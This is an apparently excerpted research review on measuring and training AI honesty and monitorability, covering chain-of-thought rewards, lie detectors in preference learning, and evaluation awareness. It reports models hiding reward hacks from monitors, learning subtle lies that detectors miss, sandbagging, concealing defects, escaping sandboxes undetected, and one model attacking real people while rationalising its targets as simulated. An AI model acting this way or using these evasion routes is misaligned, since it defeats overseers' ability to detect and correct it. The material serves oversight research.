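To estimate this, the researchers have the model attempt each prompt n times and check how probable each output would be after the reasoning from every attempt. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))] ÷ length of o_i.

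Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning from its own attempt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98 with natural logarithms. The reward would be zero if the output had the same probability after all four, as it would if the reasoning were generic enough to fit any output.

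A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect misconduct. If Y is the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The first term on the right is information about the misconduct, and the second is about everything else in the output. A model could raise its score by describing its variable names in detail while leaving out any cheating. It could also copy its answer into its reasoning, or develop a private code that links the reasoning to the output but that no monitor can read.

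The first experiments added this reward to training that also rewarded a model for passing tests and satisfying a monitor. In a coding task without the new reward, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to hacking. With the new reward, it gradually stopped hacking, and the monitor remained accurate. The new reward helped less in a task of translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where hacking became less common but didn't disappear.

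### Repairing models that had become hard to monitor

In a second paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the researchers used the objective as a separate stage of training, with no reward for completing tasks and no feedback from a monitor. The training maximises

LCVaR₀.₇₅(r), subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

LCVaR₀.₇₅ is the average reward over the least informative 75% of attempts, so the model can't raise its score by improving only reasoning that is already clear. D measures how far the model has changed the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, and ε is the limit on that change. The limit makes a private code harder to develop, because giving old phrases new meanings would change which outputs follow them.

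The researchers tested the method on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One had learned to write shorter reasoning. Another had learned to pass coding tests while hiding hacks from a monitor. Training on invented documents had taught the third, a customer-support model, to conceal product defects. Some of those documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it.

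| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | Judge's score for complete and readable reasoning (0 to 4) | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Pressure from a monitor | Share of hacks that a monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Invented documents | Share of false denials that a monitor flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the model with short reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the average loss in monitorability on one set of science questions but only 24% on a set of mathematics problems, so Anwar and colleagues are too generous when they write that it recovers most or all of the loss. A plain reward for longer reasoning also did fairly well on this model, so some of the gain may come from writing more. In the coding task, however, the monitor flagged only 3.9% of hacks when length was rewarded, even though the reasoning was about as long as with the new method.

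The models' behaviour also improved, although nothing in the reward favoured good behaviour. The coding model's hacking rate fell from 86% to 27%, and its rate of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. The customer-support model falsely denied defects in 24.5% of relevant cases, down from 55.6%, though the rate had been only 0.7% before the invented documents. The researchers found that the coding model mainly shifted towards the kind of reasoning that it had already tended to follow with correct code. Writing an honest plan and carrying it out was apparently an easy way to make its output predictable.

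The limit on changes to the outputs had a large effect in the coding task. Without it, the monitor flagged 54.5% of hacks but also 20.1% of other attempts, compared with 3.9% of other attempts with the limit. Because hacking had also become less common without the limit, only about a quarter of the flags would have been correct, compared with about 78% with it. A developer who looked only at the share of hacks caught would have chosen the version with many more false alarms.

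Copying the answer into the reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers deleted detected copies from the reasoning, monitorability hardly changed. In the earlier paper, they also tried to provoke gaming by telling a model how the reward worked. Without this explanation, 3.8% of its reasoning contained at least two copies of the answer. This rose to 55.1% when they told it in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they described the estimator and how to exploit it.

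Anwar and colleagues found explicit attempts to game the grader in at most 1.1% of cases and concluded that gaming made no meaningful difference to the score. But average mutual information was 26% higher under the first prompt and 14% higher under the second than with no explanation. A model can copy its answer more often without writing about gaming the reward, so the rise in copying is a better warning sign than the rate of explicit attempts. A copied answer is also of little use to a monitor that can already see the output.

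Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish how well the improvement survives more training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Later training could make the reasoning uninformative again, for example by rewarding a model for passing tests while hiding hacks from a monitor, as the coding model's earlier training did.

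## Training with a lie detector in the loop

Training can directly change a model's confessions and chains of thought, because the model writes them. A lie detector that reads the model's activations seems harder to fool, and developers could use one to decide which answers to reward. Experiments since 2025 show that training with a detector in this way can make a model much more honest or teach it to tell lies that the detector misses. The result depends largely on how many lies the detector catches.

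### How the method works

A company that trains a chatbot on people's preferences can afford quick reviewers for most answers, but they may prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth. Careful reviewers would notice the lie, but having them check every answer would cost too much. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) propose a method for this problem called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Careful reviewers label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a lie detector on those labels. The detector then scores the remaining answers. Careful reviewers read the ones it flags, quick reviewers read the rest, and the model learns from their combined preferences.

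To test the method, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains some facts, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

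The researchers used 5% of the examples to train the detector and set its cutoff, 5% for the final test and the rest for preference learning. The detector read activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiment. A fixed rule stood in for the reviewers. It assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, and preferred an answer with reward a to one with reward b with probability

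e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b).

The simulated reviewers chose a lie over the truth 73% of the time when the lie went undetected and 12% of the time when it was detected.

The method is most attractive when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 of those lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Careful reviewers would read 3,000 answers to find the 300 lies for training, then the 15,000 answers the detector flags. If they instead read 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies.

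### When lying should stop paying

If the detector has a true positive rate of t, the average lie earns

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if t is below one third. In the example with rare lies, the average lie would earn 1.55 with random checks and −0.4 with the detector, so even a mediocre detector seems good enough.

Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, an on-policy algorithm that compares several of a model's own answers to each prompt. When the lie detector's true positive rate was below about 75%, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, even though lies in the data received far less reward on average than truthful answers.

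The formula assumes that the detector catches the model's lies at the average rate, but a model that learns which lies escape detection will be caught less often. Suppose 70% of the lies in the data are obvious ones that the detector catches 95% of the time, and the other 30% are subtle ones that it catches 10% of the time. The overall true positive rate is about 70%, and the average lie earns about −0.1. But an obvious lie earns −0.85 and a subtle one earns 1.7, so a model that tells only subtle lies earns more than an honest one.

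This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't measure detection rates for different kinds of lie. But it fits the results well, because the detector used in training almost always missed the trained models' lies, so those lies would have earned a reward close to 2. Cundy and Gleave also note that their average-reward calculation applies to a model that can't fool the detector.

### Why better detectors produced honesty

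Models trained with very accurate detectors became mostly honest, although the same reasoning seems to predict lying at any true positive rate below 100%, because some lies will always pass. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (on-policy) | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO (on-policy) | 95% | 8% |
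| DPO (off-policy) | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, often about trivial matters or when the prompt said that outsiders were forcing it to lie. The 8% therefore suggests a real improvement, but its exact size is hard to determine. GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so judging errors could account for much of the 8%.

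Cundy and Gleave think accurate detectors work partly because they leave few undetected lies to learn from. During training, GRPO uses a reward model, a separate model that has learned to predict the reviewers' preferences, instead of the detector or the reviewers themselves. The 58,500 examples for preference learning contain about 17,550 undetected lies if the detector catches 70%, but only 585 if it catches 99%. With so few examples, the reward model may never learn what distinguishes undetected lies from detected ones.

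Results from a second reward model, trained directly on the assigned rewards, only partly support this explanation. The model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when that rate was 88%. Over the same range, the share of answers that were lies fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in recognition alone could cause such a large drop in lying. However, it could do so if behaviour switches sharply once one strategy receives slightly more reward than another, as in the shared-budget model of effort.

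If this explanation is right, the honesty depends on the reward model being unable to recognise successful lies. With the second reward model, which could learn more from the same data, the detector had to be more accurate for GRPO to produce honest models. More capable reward models might also learn to recognise successful lies from fewer examples.

Catching more lies also means wrongly flagging more honest answers. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers caught about 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of honest answers. In the basic method, these false flags only give careful reviewers more to read, because the reviewers still recognise honest answers and reward them.

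### Exploration and the KL penalty

DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the data. Models trained this way lied in under 25% of answers when the detector's true positive rate was realistic. They lied more with much weaker detectors, but never in more than 65% of answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

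GRPO has a better chance of discovering how to evade the detector. It generates eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model's scores show which of them work best. DPO sees one truthful answer and one lie, which differ in many ways besides how detectable the lie is. It can still learn how often reviewers prefer lies in general. At a true positive rate of 82%, they prefer the lie in

0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 73% ≈ 23%

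of pairs. The DPO model in the table lied in 15% of its answers, which is fairly close to this and gives little sign that it had learned to choose lies that pass.

Off-policy training is not a complete solution, because the exploration in on-policy training helps a model find better answers as well as better lies. Cundy and Gleave cite comparisons in which on-policy algorithms consistently performed better.

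A stronger KL penalty also reduced lying under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.5 cut the lying rate from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 91%, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

The formula for ideal training under a KL penalty shows why the weight can matter so much. Suppose the starting model tells lies that pass in 5% of its answers and tells the truth in the other 95%. If the reward model scores these answers correctly at 2 and 1, the share of lies rises to

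0.05e^(2/0.5) ÷ [0.05e^(2/0.5) + 0.95e^(1/0.5)] ≈ 28%

with β = 0.5, but to 99.9% with β = 0.1. The penalty keeps the model honest only because it started out mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, and that developers of reasoning models use ever weaker KL penalties, so this protection may be impractical for them.

### What the evasive answers still gave away

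Almost all the answers from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's cutoff used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers usually do. A stricter cutoff could therefore have caught many of the lies. Coached simulators produced a similar pattern on the memory tests, where their scores moved closer to those of real patients without matching them.

Suppose a stricter cutoff catches 80% of the remaining lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. Then 99% of the flags would be correct for a model that lies 93% of the time, but only 59% would be correct for the DPO model, which lied 15% of the time. A developer who doesn't know how often their model lies could start by having careful reviewers read a sample of the answers just below the old cutoff.

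The detector always read the original model's activations, even when it scored a trained model's answers, so training could defeat it only by changing the text of the answers, not how the trained model represents lies internally. The detector responded to more than style. In tests on one example, it gave a lie a probability above 0.999 even when the researchers translated it into Russian or put it into verse. But it relied partly on surface features, and the researchers wrote a lie that it scored at only 0.07.

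### Larger models

The method could work better or worse with a bigger model, whose activations may separate lies from honest answers more clearly but whose reward model may also be better at learning which lies get past the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The study used on-policy training and adjusted the KL penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its starting point.

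With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. This decline with model size was robust for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies but much less certain for weaker detectors, partly because the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

To compare all the models, Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated these percentages by counting a lie as undetected if the detector gave it a probability of deception below 99.9%. A cutoff that high caught only about 80% of lies in the original experiment, so the more sensitive cutoff used in training would probably have flagged some of the lies counted here as undetected. Some of the smallest model's lies may also have been mistakes, since the judge could assess only whether an answer misrepresented the facts in the prompt.

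The improvement with scale came even though larger reward models, at true positive rates up to 80%, more clearly favored undetected lies over honest answers, which should have encouraged lying. But larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, after the first stage of training, and the limit on drift kept them close to that starting point. In a statistical analysis, the two influences were about equally strong in most of the experiments. The improvement may therefore depend on keeping the limit, since a large model allowed to drift much further would lose some of the benefit of its honest start while still being trained with the more capable reward model.

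### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Both experiments usually trained the detector on the same kind of conversation it later judged. A developer may have no labelled lies of the right kind, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on the MASK benchmark and on a set of 612 simple factual statements, then used them on DolusChat. Undetected deception stayed about as low as before, but the detectors flagged far more honest answers. The table shows their reported false positive rates for detectors set to catch 90% of lies.

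| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other data | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

If one answer in ten is a lie, 97% of the DolusChat detector's flags on Llama would be right. That share falls to 42% at a false positive rate of 14%, and to 13% at a rate of 67%. Careful reviewers would then spend most of their time on honest answers, which removes the reason for using a detector.

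A mismatch can also arise when the topic stays the same. The researchers trained the detector on answers written by other models and then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama's own answers. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training the detector on Llama's own answers reduced the problem.

False positives matter in a different way in a cheaper version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, which automatically gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. If the detector flags a share F of honest answers, honesty earns 1 − 2F on average, so it still beats the average lie when

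F < (3t − 1) ÷ 2.

With t = 0.9, F can be as high as 85%. This may be why the cheaper version did no worse in a test where the false positive rate reached about 50%. But an honest model's best strategy is then to tell the truth in a way that also satisfies the detector, so even an honest model would be trained partly to look honest.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in another type of detector, Gemma models trained to classify whether a conversation contains a lie. The detectors' AUROC, the chance that they score a random lie higher than a random honest answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between situations that looked alike on the surface, and those trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging.

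Unreliable labels may explain part of this failure. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their original labels, about 25% changed. A model that switches to a user's wrong opinion may be lying, or it may have been unsure and changed its mind. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise agreement instead of deception.

### The limits of the artificial task

In DolusChat, the facts that expose a lie are always in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting somewhat contrived and expect a monitor that reads the text to do better there than a detector that reads activations. Activation-based detectors would be most valuable when the model has information that the monitor lacks, a case these experiments didn't test.

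The simulated reviewers are also unusually easy to model. They always compare a truthful answer with a lie, and their rule ignores how helpful or well written the answers are. Real reviewers compare answers that differ in many ways, and often both are honest. This could make successful lies harder for a reward model to identify, or it could give lies extra reward for being helpful in other respects. The true positive rate at which models switch from lying to honesty will probably differ in real training, so a developer shouldn't treat 75% or 90% as a safe level. Neither experiment used reasoning models.

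### Models prompted to lie and models trained to lie

Researchers usually train and test lie detectors on models they have told to lie, or on lies that other models wrote. Developers worry more about models that learned to lie during training. *Did you lie?* compared how well detectors work on these two kinds of lying.

For prompted lying, the researchers asked a model trivia questions it could answer correctly, but gave it instructions or a role that encouraged a false answer. For trained lying, they created 13 models with hidden behaviours. For example, one believed its user was female, and another deliberately did badly at mathematics questions in English. The models mentioned these behaviours in their reasoning but denied them when asked.

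A model trained to repeat a falsehood may believe it or repeat it by reflex, and in either case there is no lie to detect. The researchers therefore checked whether the hidden beliefs affected other tasks. For example, a model that believed its user was female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. In such tests, the models with beliefs about gender behaved as intended 60% of the time for one version of Qwen and 78% for a newer one.

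The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates. Guessing would score 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on trained lying. That figure overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

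Training does not explain all of the decline. The researchers also instructed ordinary models to behave like the ones with hidden beliefs about gender. The first and third detectors did little better than chance on these prompted models too, so they seem to be bad at detecting this kind of lie whether it comes from training or prompting. The second detector scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which makes training a more likely cause of its fall to 0.65.

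Poorly placed cutoffs also account for some of the loss. The AUROC of the first two detectors fell only to 0.75, so they still ranked many lies above honest answers. If their scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the best cutoff would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. That would be a large improvement for the first detector, but both detectors would still be far from reliable.

The researchers set each cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If the second detector also wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers in these tests, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught only 31% of lies, which is below the break-even point of one third. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, the average lie would then earn slightly more than the truth, even if the model had learned nothing about evading the detector.

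None of the 13 models had trained against a detector, and new detectors are rarely tested on models that have. At a 2026 workshop of about 25 researchers, documenting how a detector transfers to new kinds of data was rated essential in 12 of 15 votes (*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, 2026). Documenting how it holds up under optimisation pressure was rated essential in only two of 16, and several participants considered that a separate research question. A detector's published accuracy therefore usually comes from tests on models that have had no chance to adapt to it.

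## Whether models respond to tests as people do

The research on faked questionnaires is a useful guide to transparency metrics only if models respond to tests roughly as people do. Theories of human faking all include motivation, ability and opportunity, and the comparison between models and people differs for each.

### Motivation

Job applicants who fake test answers do so to get the job. A model has nothing comparable at stake, so its "motivation" is best understood as anything in its training or prompt that makes it more likely to give answers that make it look good.

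Ordinary training seems to have this effect. For *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to six open-weight models before and after the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards the models described themselves as more open (by about 1.5 standard deviations), more agreeable (about 0.5) and less neurotic (about 1). Their conscientiousness scores did not change significantly, whereas applicants inflate that trait as much as any other.

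These new self-descriptions could be accurate, since training may really make a model more agreeable. A shift that appears only under testing would be better evidence of faking. In some earlier work, models that detected an evaluation shifted towards more desirable personality profiles, although nobody had told them to.

### Faking good on request

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They invented 50 characters with known levels of the five main personality traits. Each model played every character and rated 60 statements twice, once as honestly as possible and once to make the best possible impression. The researchers estimated the traits with an item-response model and calculated, for each trait,

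d_z = average shift from honest to fake-good ÷ standard deviation of the shifts,

reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more flattering score.

Every model shifted in the flattering direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable in size to those of people told to fake. The comparison is rough because d_z divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, while the d in most studies of applicants divides it by the standard deviation of people's scores. If honest and faked scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.9, a d_z of 1 corresponds to a d of only 0.45.

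The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, and the two statements in a pair differed by only 0.03 points on average. In an invented example, the model has to say whether "I finish what I start" or "I cheer people up" describes the character better, and by how much. It can't fully claim both virtues, so trying to look good doesn't determine its answer. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, though some models still shifted noticeably.

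The paired format's scores matched the characters' true traits less closely, although for most models the correlation stayed at 0.5 or higher. Some of this drop may come from collecting 30 answers instead of 60. The shorter test probably also makes the format look a little better at preventing faking than it is, because noisier estimates make the shifts vary more, which reduces d_z.

Like the experiments that tell people to fake, this one measures what models can do on request, not how often they would do it unprompted. The models were also improving an invented character's image, not their own. The paired format could still be useful for transparency metrics. A hint test could apply the same principle by deducting points when a model cites a hint that had no effect, which would penalize mentioning every hint to look candid.

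### Self-reports and behaviour

Personality questionnaires are useful for hiring because people's answers predict, to some extent, what they do. Han and colleagues tested whether this holds for 12 models trained as assistants. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion to test whether it would change its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

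Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, at 82%.

This test was hard to pass because the researchers analysed each model separately, so a link could appear only in the small differences between repeated runs of the same model. Studies of people compare different individuals, who vary much more. A questionnaire could rank the 12 models correctly by agreeableness and still fail this test.

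A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the self-reports on purpose. When the prompt told models to be agreeable, they rated themselves as much more agreeable, with no detectable change in how often they gave way to the user.

A more capable model showed a similar gap in a much more serious situation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

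If a person did this, we would probably conclude they were lying or didn't care. With a model, the answer and the attack are responses to different prompts, and training may never have made them consistent. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model's self-description predicts its conduct, even as modestly as an applicant's does.

### Control over written reasoning

People can usually keep a thought to themselves. The nearest equivalent for a model that reasons in writing is to use something without mentioning it in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured a simple version of this ability. The researchers added an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords, to more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks, and scored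 each model by how often it complied.

The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one small model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

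These figures depend on which models are included. The Decoder, reporting on the accompanying paper, gives 36.1% as the highest score. In October 2026 Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, was less reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This seems to contradict the March result, but that came from one small model trained only on mathematics. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, since solving equations gives a model little practice at following instructions about style.

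The November study also looked at how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. This ability improves as the underlying text predictor gets better, and with some changes to a model's architecture. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this has less need to censor its reasoning, because it can leave more of the work unwritten.

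UK AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Those models were explicitly told to omit the content, and the tests don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

Models are still worse than people at deliberately hiding their thoughts, though the gap is closing. This weakness offers only limited protection against learned impression management. In Google's small training run, silent hacks became more common even though nobody asked the model to hide anything. Training can select for reasoning that leaves out the hack even if the model couldn't follow an instruction to leave it out. OpenAI similarly warned in March that direct optimisation pressure could damage monitorability even if models have little control over their reasoning.

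### Recognising a test

An applicant always knows when they are filling in a questionnaire. It is becoming unrealistic for evaluators to hope, as they often do, that an AI model can't tell a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only in tests. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

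*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure from Anthropic's own audits that is stricter than checking whether a model considered that it might be in a test. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The measure can therefore count cases where the model never mentioned a test in writing. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

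cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reported how common this awareness was but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. The omission matters because awareness can look exactly like improvement. If a model misbehaves in a share m₁ of the runs it takes for tests and a share m₀ of the others, and it takes a share q of all runs for tests, evaluators will measure

q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀.

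If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs where it recognises a test (m₁) and 20% of runs where it doesn't (m₀), raising the share of runs in which it recognises the test (q) from 30% to 80% lowers the measured rate from 14.6% to 5.6%, even though the model behaves no better in either kind of run.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in the scenario from July. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't would not settle the question, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion probably differ in other ways too. Evaluators would need to change only the model's belief about being tested.

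Awareness can also make a model look worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks it is being tested may decide that nothing it does matters, whereas an applicant in that position tries to look good. The formula still works, but with m₁ larger than m₀, so greater awareness would make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The advice seems right, since this model was wrong to think its targets were simulated.

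Opportunity also depends on what the monitor can check. In another of UK AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

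Knowledge of a monitor can also change what models write, as Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found when they trained models on documents describing one.

### Why training resembles test coaching

In most faking studies, people take a test once or twice and never learn how convincing they were. A model trained on a transparency metric gets feedback on every attempt, and a training run may contain many thousands of attempts.

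A reward is only a number, so it conveys much less than a coach would, such as a lawyer who explains that a questionnaire counts rare symptoms. But small advantages accumulate over many updates. Suppose 1% of a model's reports contain a reassuring phrase that the grader slightly favours, and each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.01. After 100 updates, 2.7% of reports contain the phrase, which a developer might not notice, and after 1,000 updates more than 99% contain it.

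The result is closer to test coaching than to symptom coaching, because training reinforces any answer that gets past the grader, including answers that exploit weaknesses nobody has identified. A human coach can pass on only what somebody already knows about the test. The retailer's employees had only a crude rumour. Reinforcement learning against the same questionnaire would have kept adjusting the answers as long as the score improved.

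This process does not require an intention to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It treats the spread of a trait as a matter of selection, as a biologist might study why a colour spread through a moth population without assuming the moths chose it.

### Where the human evidence is too hopeful

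The human evidence overstates how well a metric will hold up mainly when developers train on that metric. Some validity scales, such as the MMPI-2's Fp, still work fairly well on coached people, partly because an hour of advice doesn't teach anyone which answers real patients almost never give. A model that received its Fp score after every attempt could learn which answers those are. When models learned to evade Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, it failed much more completely than validity scales usually do against coached people.

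Many validity scales also depend on mistakes people make when pretending, such as exaggerating the symptoms of an unfamiliar illness. If a model leaves shortcuts out of its reports merely because training made such omissions more common, it isn't pretending and has no separate honest account to reveal by mistake. A warning may have restrained some of the retailer's applicants, but it can't deter a habit that involves no weighing of risks.

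People also tend to stop faking when the stakes disappear, but a trained model has no equivalent low-stakes state to return to. Training changes the model itself, so a habit of evasive reporting can carry over into ordinary use, where no grader is present and a user needs the truth.

### Where the human evidence is too gloomy

That same permanence can also help a developer. Coaching changes an applicant's answers but not their conscientiousness, so experiments on coaching can hardly find anything except better faking. Rejecting applicants over a questionnaire doesn't make them more organised either. In the score S = h + f, h stays fixed in these cases, but training can raise it in a model. Training with Cundy and Gleave's most accurate detectors produced models that lied less than the original.

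Anwar and colleagues provide further evidence that rewards can improve the underlying property. They used a reward for informative reasoning to repair models that earlier training had made harder to monitor, and they also applied it to models without such damage. In the latter, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning, and so did probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The reward didn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the models had not simply learned to satisfy the monitor.

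Developers can also study a model in ways that psychologists cannot study an applicant. They can keep a copy from before the training and ask both versions the same questions. They can start every run with no memory of the last one, which removes the order effects that complicate repeated testing of people. Järviniemi and colleagues could put Mythos 5 back into copies of the same situation and vary what they asked it, which an investigator of a real crime cannot do with a suspect.

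Even a weak test can be useful when it is repeated many times. A questionnaire that catches 49% of fakers and wrongly flags 10% of honest people is a poor basis for rejecting one applicant, because a single flag could easily be a mistake. But if a test with the same error rates were applied to 1,000 answers from one model, it would flag about 100 if all the answers were honest and about 217 if 30% were deceptive, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The developer wouldn't know which answers were deceptive but would have good evidence that many were. This works only if the developer knows the false positive rate for honest answers of the same kind, and if training hasn't taught the model to pass that particular test.

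Access to a model's internals is of limited help. Anthropic's audits could look for awareness of testing that the model never wrote down, but the lie detectors in *Did you lie?* performed far worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Reruns are also limited, because Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the people involved were simulated, which is true in a rerun.

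## How to tell whether a model became more honest or only better at the test

When a model's score on a transparency metric rises during training, a developer can run four checks to find out why. A comparison run shows whether the reward caused the rise, and a held-out measure shows whether the improvement extends beyond the metric. Tasks where the truth is known show whether the model's behavior changed, and retesting after further training shows whether the change lasts.

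### A comparison run without the reward

The developer trains a second copy of the starting model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but measures transparency without rewarding it. If the score rises 30 points with the reward and 10 without it, ordinary training probably accounts for about 10 of the 30. Google used a comparison run this way to study its accidental penalty.

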